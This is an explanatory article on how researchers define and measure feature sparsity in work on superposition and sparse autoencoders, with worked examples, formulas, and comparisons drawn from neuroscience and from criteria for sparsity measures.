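# Defining and measuring feature sparsity in research on superposition and sparse autoencoders

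## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Feature sparsity is the idea that a neural network represents a very large number of properties of its inputs, only a few of which are present at any one time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use this idea to explain how a network could store more properties than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They also use it to guide the training of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate the stored properties. "Sparse" has slightly different meanings in these two uses, which causes a good deal of confusion.

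### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation. If the list has 512 numbers, the layer has 512 dimensions, and the activation is a vector in a 512-dimensional space.

Single entries of that list, often called neurons, tend to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions in the space are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. In a famous example from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

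A feature, as the term is used here, is a property of the input that researchers assume a network represents, usually as a direction. No definition is fully satisfactory. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would count a mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature. The second, "any property that humans understand", would exclude properties nobody has noticed yet, such as a chemical regularity that a network may use to predict protein structure. They loosely settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

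The linear feature model turns the idea into an equation. It treats an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is that feature's strength. Strengths are zero or positive, and most are zero on any given input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". All other features would have strength zero at that token.

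The model is linear only in how it adds features together. It doesn't restrict how the network computes each feature, and whether a token names a country, for example, is a complicated function of the text. Real networks may also contain representations that don't fit the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane, which one direction with one strength cannot describe. How common such cases are is still an open question.

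### Three features in two dimensions

A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a model represents more than $m$ features in that space, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

Three features in a plane are enough to see the consequences. Shi and colleagues place the three directions 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. The simplest way to read feature $i$ back from an activation is to take the dot product of $x$ with $f_i$, which gives

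$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the desired strength. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with this feature's direction. Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives the following results.

| True strengths | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
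| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two features are active, their readings shrink, and a weak feature's reading can fall to zero if the other feature is strong.

The errors in the cases with two active features come from the readout. Every point in the plane lies on one of the three directions or between two neighbouring ones, so a procedure that searches for the combination with the fewest active features would recover 1, 0.4, 0 exactly. No procedure can recover the last row, because the three directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, the same as for an input with no active features.

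For $N$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least $\sqrt{(N-m)/(m(N-1))}$, a bound that Shi and colleagues take from the mathematics of signal design. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which the triangle achieves. Larger spaces allow much smaller overlaps. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.04. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations with known feature directions, measures overlap by finding each feature's largest absolute dot product with any other feature and averaging these values. The triangle would score 0.5, and perpendicular directions would score 0.

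### Why rarity makes interference cheap

Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. At least one is active on about 3% of inputs, but two or more are active together on only about 0.03%. Since the ReLU corrects the readout when only one feature is active, the readout errs only on that 0.03%. A network that avoided all overlap would have to drop one feature, and would then be wrong about it on 1% of inputs. If each feature were instead active on half of inputs, two or more would be active together half of the time, and overlap would look like a very bad choice.

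That is most of the intuition behind superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on synthetic data started to overlap their features as those features became rarer. The arithmetic works only with the ReLU. Without it, an active feature leaves an error of −0.5 on each of the other two even when neither of them is active, and a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

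It also depends on the features being independent. If two of them are always active together, on the same 1% of inputs, the readout is wrong on all of those inputs, even though each feature is rare.

In a large network, interference also depends on how many features are active at once, because small overlaps add up. If 4,096 directions are arranged as well as the bound could allow and twenty features are active at strength 1, their total interference on some absent feature is about 0.8 in the worst case, nearly as large as a real signal.

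### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained network, researchers see only the activations and must infer both the feature directions and their strengths. Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if the layer uses superposition.

Sparse coding, or sparse dictionary learning, is the older family of methods for this problem. It looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the strength of each direction in an activation means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. Bricken and colleagues point out that this is possible only because most of the unknowns are zero. Solving the problem exactly is still computationally intractable in general.

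A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheaper approximation. It has two parts. The encoder computes a list of strengths $z$ from the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $z_j$ belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. In its basic form, training minimises

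$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of strength used, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The columns of the decoder have length 1; otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by making the strengths tiny and the columns huge. Later designs such as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU control the number of active latents by other means.

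The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose exactly one of the three features is active on each input, at strength 1. A dictionary of the three true directions rebuilds every activation exactly, with one active latent and total strength 1. A dictionary of four arrows pointing right, left, up and down also rebuilds every activation exactly, though most of its arrows don't match a feature. If $f_1$ points right, the four-arrow dictionary needs one latent for $f_1$ but two for $f_2$ or $f_3$, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its total strength averages about 1.24 across the three features. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

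This preference is not guaranteed to hold on messier data. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, the four arrows still reconstruct the activation perfectly, but dot products with the true directions give half of each feature's strength. When $\lambda$ is small, such inputs favor the wrong dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to the classical algorithms for two reasons. An SAE can handle very large datasets, such as the 8 billion activations they used from a layer of 512 neurons. A stronger algorithm might also recover features that the network itself cannot extract with only matrix multiplications and ReLUs.

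### The table of strengths

If someone knew every feature of a network and its strength on every input, they could record those strengths in a table with inputs as rows and features as columns. Here is a small invented example.

| Token | country | North America | starts with C | noun | past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chile | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
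| Mexico | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| walked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A row is sparse if few features are active on that input. "River" has one active feature and "Canada" has four. A column is sparse if the feature is active on few inputs. "Past tense" is active on one of the six tokens, and "noun" on five. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues), an earlier paper on learning features from images and sound, uses the neuroscience terms population sparsity for the row and lifetime sparsity for the column, although its own table has features as rows and inputs as columns. It also notes that either kind of sparsity can occur without the other.

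Two columns are sparse as a pair if they are seldom nonzero in the same row. In this table, "noun" and "past tense" are never both nonzero, but "country" is nonzero in every row where "North America" is. Interference between features depends on how often they are active together, which counting each column separately does not show.

Sparsity can also depend on how evenly the values are spread. "Chile" and "Mexico" each have three active features and a total strength of 2.2, but nearly all of the strength is in one cell for "Chile", while it is divided almost evenly for "Mexico". One could reasonably call "Chile" sparser, even though the two have the same count and L1 sum. Some neuroscientists define sparseness in a similar way. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* defines it by how heavy the tails of the distribution of responses are.

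The superposition literature starts by defining sparsity for each feature across inputs. In the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, the sparsity $S_i$ of a feature is the probability that it is zero, on the grounds that many features of the natural world "only rarely occur". The L1 penalty is less specific. Averaged over the training data, it is proportional to the total activation across all latents and inputs, and the same total can come from many latents that each fire rarely or from a few that fire on nearly every input. The term "sparse autoencoder" has also been used for different methods. The sparse autoencoders that Ngiam and colleagues compared their method with had a target activity for each unit, which constrains that unit's activity across inputs.

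### Features and latents

For a real language model, nobody has the true table. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can state the average number of active features per input only for toy data, where they chose which features fire. An SAE provides an estimated table with latents as columns, and researchers choose even the number of columns. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of the same model, though the layer cannot have had a different number of features each time. Shi and colleagues relay a similar caution from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs released in 2024. Its latents probably overlap a good deal, and 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

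A feature belongs to the network under study (or to the theory about it), while a latent is a unit of the SAE. They need separate names because a latent may match one feature, blend several, or match none. Early papers did not distinguish the two terms. Bricken and colleagues call the encoder's outputs "feature activations", and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses "dictionary features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, following the Gemma Scope paper, keep "feature" for the concept and "latent" for the unit, and acknowledge that this breaks with earlier usage.

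The older vocabulary makes it particularly easy to confuse the sparsity of SAE latents with the sparsity of the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues reason that if a network uses superposition, its feature activations should be sparse. But SAE latents will be sparse because the training objective penalizes their activity. A measurement on latents therefore reflects both the network and the chosen value of $\lambda$, so it cannot by itself establish how sparse the network's own features are.

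## Choosing what is sparse: the feature, the input or the pair

Sparsity can be a property of a feature, an input or a pair of features, which correspond to a column, a row or two columns in the table of strengths. Writers on superposition use all three meanings, often without saying which one they mean. In the simplest synthetic data the three rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse.

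### Three definitions

Elhage and colleagues call a feature sparse when it is rarely active. They observe that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge or dog head, and that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. In their synthetic data, feature $i$ is zero with probability $S_i$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They usually give every feature the same sparsity, $S$. A feature's firing frequency, $p_i = 1 - S_i$, is the share of inputs on which it is active, so a feature with a sparsity of 0.95 fires on 5% of inputs. Both values depend on the set of inputs. A Martin Luther King feature would be rare in a random sample of the web but common in a history of the civil rights movement.

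Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long vector from a shorter list of measurements, defines sparsity separately for each vector. Recovery is often possible if the long vector is $k$-sparse, meaning at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) apply the same idea to language models as the "sparsity hypothesis" that only a small number of features are active on any input. In their formal version, a weighted sum of $k$ feature directions approximates a typical activation, with $k$ much smaller than the number of dimensions.

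Because the definition says "approximates", $k$ depends on how much error is allowed. In the previous section's table, the four active features of "Canada" have strengths 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If their directions are perpendicular, dropping the weakest, "starts with C", loses only 3.5% of the activation's squared length. So $k$ is 4 if the sum must be exact and 3 if an error of 5% of the squared length is acceptable.

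The third meaning appears mostly in explanations of superposition for newcomers. *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, a walkthrough of Elhage and colleagues' paper, introduces sparse features as ones that "rarely co-occur". Another explainer, *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, defines the sparsity of a set of features as how much they tend not to activate at the same time, and gives the example of detectors for dogs, cats and giraffes. A single feature cannot be sparse in this sense, because co-occurrence requires at least two features.

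This reading is understandable, because interference between two features matters most when both are active. In the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, features fire independently, so any two are both active on $(1-S)^2$ of inputs. Raising $S$ therefore makes each feature rarer, leaves fewer features active per input and makes every pair less likely to co-occur. The walkthrough later switches to defining sparsity as the probability that a feature is zero, and equates 0% sparsity with features that always co-occur. That's correct at 0%, where every feature is always active. At 80% sparsity, however, two features co-occur on 4% of inputs if they are independent and on 20% if they always fire together.

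Deng and colleagues use all three ideas in one short paper. Their hypothesis is about how many features are active on each input. They support it by saying that most features should be rare, meaning active on relatively few inputs. But rare features imply few active features per input only with a further assumption about how many features there are. They also explain why one neuron might respond to several unrelated features by saying that those features do not occur together.

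### Mean L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies

A vector's L0 is the number of nonzero entries it has. For a row of the table, this is the number of features active on that input, or the number of active latents if the table comes from an SAE. Mean L0 is the average of this number over inputs. If the columns are the real features, this average is the true L0.

Let $a_{ti}$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active on input $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $T$ inputs and $N$ features,

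$$\text{mean L0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ti} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{ti}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The middle step only changes the order of addition, so the identity holds whether features are independent, always fire together or fall somewhere in between. In the invented six-token table from the previous section, the rows have 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 nonzero cells, and the columns have 3, 2, 3, 5 and 1. Both lists add up to 14, so mean L0 is 14/6, or about 2.3.

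Many features can therefore be active on the same input even if each one is rare. A million features that each fire on one input in 10,000 give a mean L0 of 100. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features might count as "much smaller than the number of dimensions". In a layer with 512 dimensions, 100 is about a fifth of the number of dimensions, and the sparsity hypothesis of Deng and colleagues looks doubtful even though every feature is rare.

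The same arithmetic applies to toy models. Elhage and colleagues split their training loss into contributions from inputs with no active features, one, two and so on, and note that the contributions from inputs with none or one dominate as $S$ approaches 1. How close to 1 $S$ must be depends on the number of features. One of their experiments has 400 features. If these are independent, about 9% of inputs have fewer than two active at $S = 0.99$, where mean L0 is 4, and about 94% do at $S = 0.999$, where mean L0 is 0.4. Reasoning that considers only one active feature at a time covers only these inputs.

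### Ten features arranged three ways

Mean L0 doesn't determine how activations are spread across features or inputs. For example, ten features can be arranged in at least three ways that all give a mean L0 of 2.

| Arrangement | Mean L0 | Variance of L0 | Active pairs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each of the ten fires on 20% of inputs | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Uneven: one fires on 100%, one on 60% and eight on 5%, independently | 2 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
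| All together: all ten fire on the same 20% of inputs | 2 | 16 | 9 |

Every feature has $S = 0.8$ in both the independent and the all-together arrangements, so the two look equally sparse when each feature is measured separately. Both also average two active features per input. But with independent features, 97% of inputs have four active features or fewer, while in the all-together arrangement one input in five has all ten active and the rest have none.

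The variance of L0 picks up the difference. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{L0}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\left(p_{ij} - p_i p_j\right)$$

The first sum depends only on the firing frequencies. For ten features that each fire 20% of the time, it is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the features are independent, $p_{ij}$ equals $p_i p_j$, so the second sum is zero and the variance is 1.6. If all ten always fire together, $p_{ij}$ is 0.2 for each of the 45 pairs, while $p_i p_j$ is 0.04. The second sum then adds 2 × 45 × 0.16 = 14.4, and the variance is 16.

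In the uneven arrangement, eight of the ten features are active a quarter as often as in the independent one, and the other two are common. The average $S$ is still 0.8. Whether the uneven arrangement counts as sparser depends on the definition, because its typical feature is sparser, its average input is equally sparse, and its most common feature isn't sparse at all.

The variance also gives the total amount of co-occurrence. An input with L0 active features has L0(L0 − 1)/2 active pairs, and averaging this over inputs gives

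$$\text{active pairs per input} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Var}(\text{L0}) + (\text{mean L0})^2 - \text{mean L0}\right)$$

So a researcher can calculate the total from the L0 of each input, without counting every pair. But the formula doesn't show which pairs co-occur, and that matters if two particular features have strongly overlapping directions. In the uneven arrangement, most of the 1.31 active pairs include the feature that is always on, even though it fires independently of all the others.

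Because the variance of L0 can't be negative, a mean L0 of 2 requires an average of at least one active pair per input, and a mean L0 of 100 requires at least 4,950. If features never co-occurred, each input would have at most one active feature. People who say that features don't co-occur usually mean that a typical pair rarely does, which is compatible with a large L0. If the million features above fire independently, any given pair is active together on one input in a hundred million, but each input has about 5,000 active pairs on average.

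Features can also be mutually exclusive without being rare. Suppose each photograph in a collection shows one dog, one cat or one giraffe, in equal numbers. The dog, cat and giraffe detectors each fire on a third of the photographs, and no two fire together. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* would count that as a very sparse set, but $S$ is only 0.67 for each feature.

### What to divide by, and which way the numbers run

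Dividing mean L0 by the number of columns $N$ gives the average firing frequency, which is one minus the average $S$. Dividing it by the number of dimensions $d$ roughly indicates how crowded the activation space is on a typical input. Suppose SAEs trained on a 512-dimensional layer keep mean L0 at 20 while the dictionary widens from 512 latents to 131,072. The first ratio falls from 3.9% to 0.015%, but the second stays at 3.9% because each activation is still a sum of about 20 directions in 512 dimensions.

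The dictionary size is a reasonable denominator for a claim about how selective the average latent is. It is a poor choice for comparing how simply two SAEs describe the same activations, because a researcher can improve the ratio by adding latents that never fire. Deng and colleagues compare $k$ with the number of dimensions, which is appropriate for a hypothesis about how the network uses its space but gives little information about how often any one feature fires.

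The scales also run in opposite directions, since greater sparsity means a higher $S$ but a lower L0. Elhage and colleagues use "80% sparsity" to mean that each feature is absent on 80% of inputs. Someone used to SAEs, where "20% density" would describe the same feature, could easily misread an "increase in sparsity" as an increase in L0. Naming the quantity, as in "mean L0 fell from 60 to 20", avoids this confusion.

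### Lifetime and population sparseness

Neuroscientists distinguished between row and column sparsity long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In their table, the columns are neurons and the rows are stimuli. They call the sparsity of a column lifetime sparseness and the sparsity of a row population sparseness. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) mentions that lifetime sparseness is often called selectivity.

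Much early work measured lifetime sparsity, although the theory was about population sparsity. Lifetime sparsity was easier to measure because an electrode next to one neuron yields a whole column of the table, while a row requires the responses of many neurons to the same stimulus. According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, experimenters and modellers seemed to treat the two as interchangeable until Willmore and Tolhurst pointed out in 2001 that they need to be distinguished.

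For simple counts, the average share of active cells per row equals the average share per column, because both are the total number of active cells divided by $T \times N$. This is the identity for mean L0 again, and it requires no independence. Row and column results can differ when researchers look at more than the averages, or when they use graded measures, which take the size of each response into account. In principal component analysis, for example, most of the activity on any one image may be in a few components, so the row scores as sparse on a graded measure. But the components with the largest variance are almost always active, as Ngiam and colleagues note, so their columns are not sparse.

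To rule this out, Ngiam and colleagues added a third property to population and lifetime sparsity. This property, high dispersal, requires every feature to have about the same mean squared activation. Their method enforces high dispersal and optimises only population sparsity, and they argue that lifetime sparsity follows. If every row has many zeros, so does the whole table. When activity is spread evenly over the columns, the zeros should be too, so every column should have many.

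Equal mean squares don't guarantee equal numbers of zeros, which weakens the argument of Ngiam and colleagues. A feature that is always active at strength 0.1 has the same mean square, 0.01, as one that is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) objects more generally that high dispersal does not guarantee that a unit will have only a few activations. Ngiam and colleagues did find lifetime sparsity in their experiments, so their argument is better read as a description of what tended to happen there.

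The 2014 paper proposes stricter requirements, under which exactly one unit is active on each input, every unit is active on the same number of inputs, and units are either fully on or off. With $N$ units, each then fires on $1/N$ of inputs, mean L0 is 1 and no two units are ever active together, so all three definitions of sparsity hold at once. However, the code can only sort inputs into $N$ groups. It would need a separate unit for every combination such as "country, North American, starts with C", which would remove most of the benefit of describing an activation as a sum of features. Ngiam and colleagues similarly describe k-means clustering as an extreme form of population sparsity. They also place sparse coding under population sparsity, but place independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, under lifetime sparsity.

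### Whether the two kinds go together in brains

Lifetime and population sparseness moved together in two animal experiments in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*. Berkes, White and Fiser recorded from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets, between eye opening and adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a film. They used a graded measure of lifetime sparseness, the matching measure of population sparseness, and "activity sparseness", which is one minus the share of neurons active above a threshold. All three fell with age in the ferrets and rose with deeper anaesthesia in rats. However, the ferrets' neurons also became more statistically dependent on one another with age.

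Berkes and colleagues took the decline as evidence that the visual cortex does not optimise for sparseness. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* weakens that inference, because it means that a system that does optimise for sparseness can also show a decline.

Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, report that the two kinds of sparsity agree closely in five areas of the monkey brain. Their measure is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses, and lower values mean sparser responses.

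| Brain area | Lifetime measure, averaged over neurons | Population measure, averaged over stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hippocampus | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Primary taste cortex | 0.745 | 0.708 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Amygdala | 0.811 | 0.813 |

Berkes and colleagues use a version of the same measure with the scale reversed, so that 0 is the least sparse and 1 the most. A value of 0.77 in the table would be about 0.24 on their scale. A reported "sparseness" of 0.77 could therefore indicate low sparsity in one paper and high sparsity in another.

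The figures for inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, come from an experiment by Franco and colleagues with 29 neurons and 20 images. Lehky and colleagues studied the same area with 674 neurons and 806 photographs and found that responses were sparser across the population than within single neurons. They traced the difference mainly to neurons having different dynamic ranges, meaning that some neurons vary their firing far more than others. They used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Franco and colleagues.

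The disagreement may arise because Franco and colleagues scaled every neuron to the same average rate before computing population sparseness, which would remove much of the variation that Lehky and colleagues identified. For example, suppose one neuron fires at 1 spike per second and another at 9, whatever the stimulus. On the measure of Rolls and Treves, each neuron scores 1, the least sparse value possible, because its response never changes. The population has a mean response of 5 and a mean squared response of 41, so it scores 25/41, or about 0.61. Scaling both neurons to the same average rate raises the population score to 1.

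Rolls and Treves, like Berkes and colleagues, state that the two averages agree if neurons respond independently. Constant responses are trivially independent, so the example shows that, for graded measures, the responses must also be on comparable scales. Similarly, if an SAE's latents have very different typical strengths, a few strong latents can make each input's activations look concentrated even if every latent fires equally often.

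## Scoring how concentrated the activation strengths are

Mean L0 counts a feature as active whether its strength is 0.01 or 4, so it cannot distinguish "Chile" from "Mexico" in the invented token table. Graded measures take strength into account, but they don't all agree. Before using any of them, a researcher has to decide how strong an activation must be to count as active, and that decision can change a count more than the choice of formula does.

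### What counts as active

The simplest rule, L0, counts every strength that isn't exactly zero. It suits SAE latents, because the ReLU turns every negative value into an exact zero, but it doesn't suit most activations inside a current language model. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods built on exact zeros worked for networks with ReLUs but don't carry over directly to modern models. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) calls L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data, since any noise turns zeros into nonzero values.

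The usual fix is to count only features whose strength exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, "Canada" (1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3) drops from four active features to three and "Chile" (2.0, 0.1, 0.1) from three to one, while "Mexico" (0.8, 0.8, 0.6) keeps all three. But the result depends on the units. If every strength doubles, "Canada" has four active features again, even though the relative strengths are the same.

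A relative threshold avoids this, but it could be set relative to the largest strength on the same token or to the largest strength the same feature reaches anywhere in the table. The strength of "starts with C" on "Canada" is 0.3, which is a quarter of the first maximum and three quarters of the second. A 50% cut-off would therefore discard it under the first rule and keep it under the second. Neither rule is obviously right, because the first favours features with a naturally large scale and the second treats a feature's scale as meaningless.

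One could instead count a feature as active when it is strong enough to change what the model does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) moved SAE training in this direction in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the frozen model, and penalise the difference between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones. A second version also penalises differences in the activations of later layers. They compared three SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, choosing SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts.

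| SAE | Mean L0 | Latents that ever fire | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE for the same loss, so much of what it reconstructs probably matters little to the prediction. But the end-to-end SAE reproduced later activations much less accurately, so the model may instead have reached similar outputs through different computations. This is less of a concern for the version that also matches later layers, and its L0 is still only about half that of the ordinary SAE.

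L0 in these experiments still counts nonzero latents, and only the training has changed. A count based entirely on effects on the output would set each latent to zero in turn and include it if the output changed by more than some amount. That also requires a threshold, though one in more meaningful units. It would miss latents that are redundant with each other, since removing either one alone might not change the output.

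Szatkowski and colleagues test how robust a model is to having the activations of its feedforward neurons made sparser. They find that the potential for sparsity grows with model size. This is a measure of how much activity a model can do without, not a count of its features.

### The formulas

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the strengths in one row of the table, none of them negative. For the Gini index, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(N)}$ are the same strengths in ascending order. For entropy, $q_j = z_j / \sum_i z_i$ is feature $j$'s share of the total.

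| Measure | Formula | Range | Concentrated codes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of nonzero $z_j$ | 0 to $N$ | low |
| L1 | $\sum_j z_j$ | 0 upwards | (depends on scale) |
| Hoyer | $\big(\sqrt{N} - \sum_j z_j / \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}\big) / (\sqrt{N} - 1)$ | 0 to 1 | high |
| Gini | $1 - 2\sum_k \frac{z_{(k)}}{\sum_j z_j} \cdot \frac{N - k + 1/2}{N}$ | 0 to $1 - 1/N$ | high |
| Participation number | $(\sum_j z_j)^2 / \sum_j z_j^2$ | 1 to $N$ | low |
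| Treves-Rolls ratio | $(\sum_j z_j)^2 / (N \sum_j z_j^2)$ | $1/N$ to 1 | low |
| Entropy, in bits | $-\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$ | 0 to $\log_2 N$ | low |
| Uncentred kurtosis | $N \sum_j z_j^4 / (\sum_j z_j^2)^2$ | 1 to $N$ | high |

The ranges for every measure except L0 and L1 assume that at least one strength is above zero. Four codes with the same total strength show how the measures differ.

| Measure | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
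|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| L1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Participation number | 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Treves-Rolls ratio | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Kurtosis | 4 | 3.28 | 1 | 4.00 |

L0 gives the last two codes the same score. All the graded measures rank the last code next to the first, as most people would on looking at it. L1 gives all four codes the same score, although it is the usual penalty for making SAEs sparse.

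The participation number is probably the easiest of these to interpret. If $k$ features are active at equal strength and the rest are zero, it equals $k$, so a value of 1.02 can be read as "effectively one active feature". *DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) uses the same formula, under the name Hoyer-Square, to remove unneeded weights from neural networks. Yang, Wen and Li chose it because it has the same range as L0 but changes smoothly, so gradient descent can optimize it. Dividing the participation number by $N$ gives the ratio that Rolls and Treves used for neurons. The Hoyer measure is also a rescaling of the participation number, and for a fixed $N$ all three measures rank codes by sparsity in the same order.

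Two raised to the power of the entropy gives a second effective number. It is 1, 1.75, 4 and 1.05 for the four codes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applies entropy to SAE features to measure how much superposition a network has.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

To choose among the many available measures, Hurley and Rickard listed criteria that a good one should meet. Four of these come from Dalton's work on measuring wealth inequality. In this analogy, a sparse code corresponds to a society where a few people own nearly everything.

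| Criterion | Change to the strengths | Sparsity should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move some strength from a stronger feature to a weaker one, without reversing their order | fall |
| Scaling | multiply every strength by the same positive number | stay the same |
| Rising Tide | add the same amount to every strength, unless all are equal | fall |
| Cloning | append an exact copy of the whole list | stay the same |
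| Bill Gates | keep increasing one strength that is already large enough | rise |
| Babies | add a feature with strength zero | rise |

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity, and only the Gini index met all six of their criteria. L0 fails Robin Hood, which requires sparsity to fall when some activation moves from a stronger feature to a weaker one, because (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both have three active features. It passes Babies, which requires sparsity to rise when a zero is added, only because Hurley and Rickard count the zeros. SAE researchers instead report the number of active latents, which doesn't change when someone adds an unused latent. L1 meets only Rising Tide, which requires sparsity to fall when every activation increases by the same amount.

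Kurtosis fails less obviously. It rises slightly when 0.01 is moved from the middle value of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest, although the result, (0.31, 0.99, 2), is more even. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning. Its score for (0, 1, 3, 5) drops from 0.48 to 0.37 when the list is written out twice, because the $\sqrt{N}$ terms in its formula don't cancel.

A graph shows why the Gini index meets the criteria. It plots the share of total strength held by the weakest 10% of features, the weakest 20% and so on. If all strengths are equal, the graph is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between them. Both axes are shares, so scaling and cloning don't change the graph. Robin Hood transfers and rising tides move it towards the diagonal, which lowers the index. The index also meets Bill Gates and Babies, because Hurley and Rickard prove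 that any measure meeting Robin Hood and Scaling meets Bill Gates, and that any measure meeting Cloning as well meets Babies.

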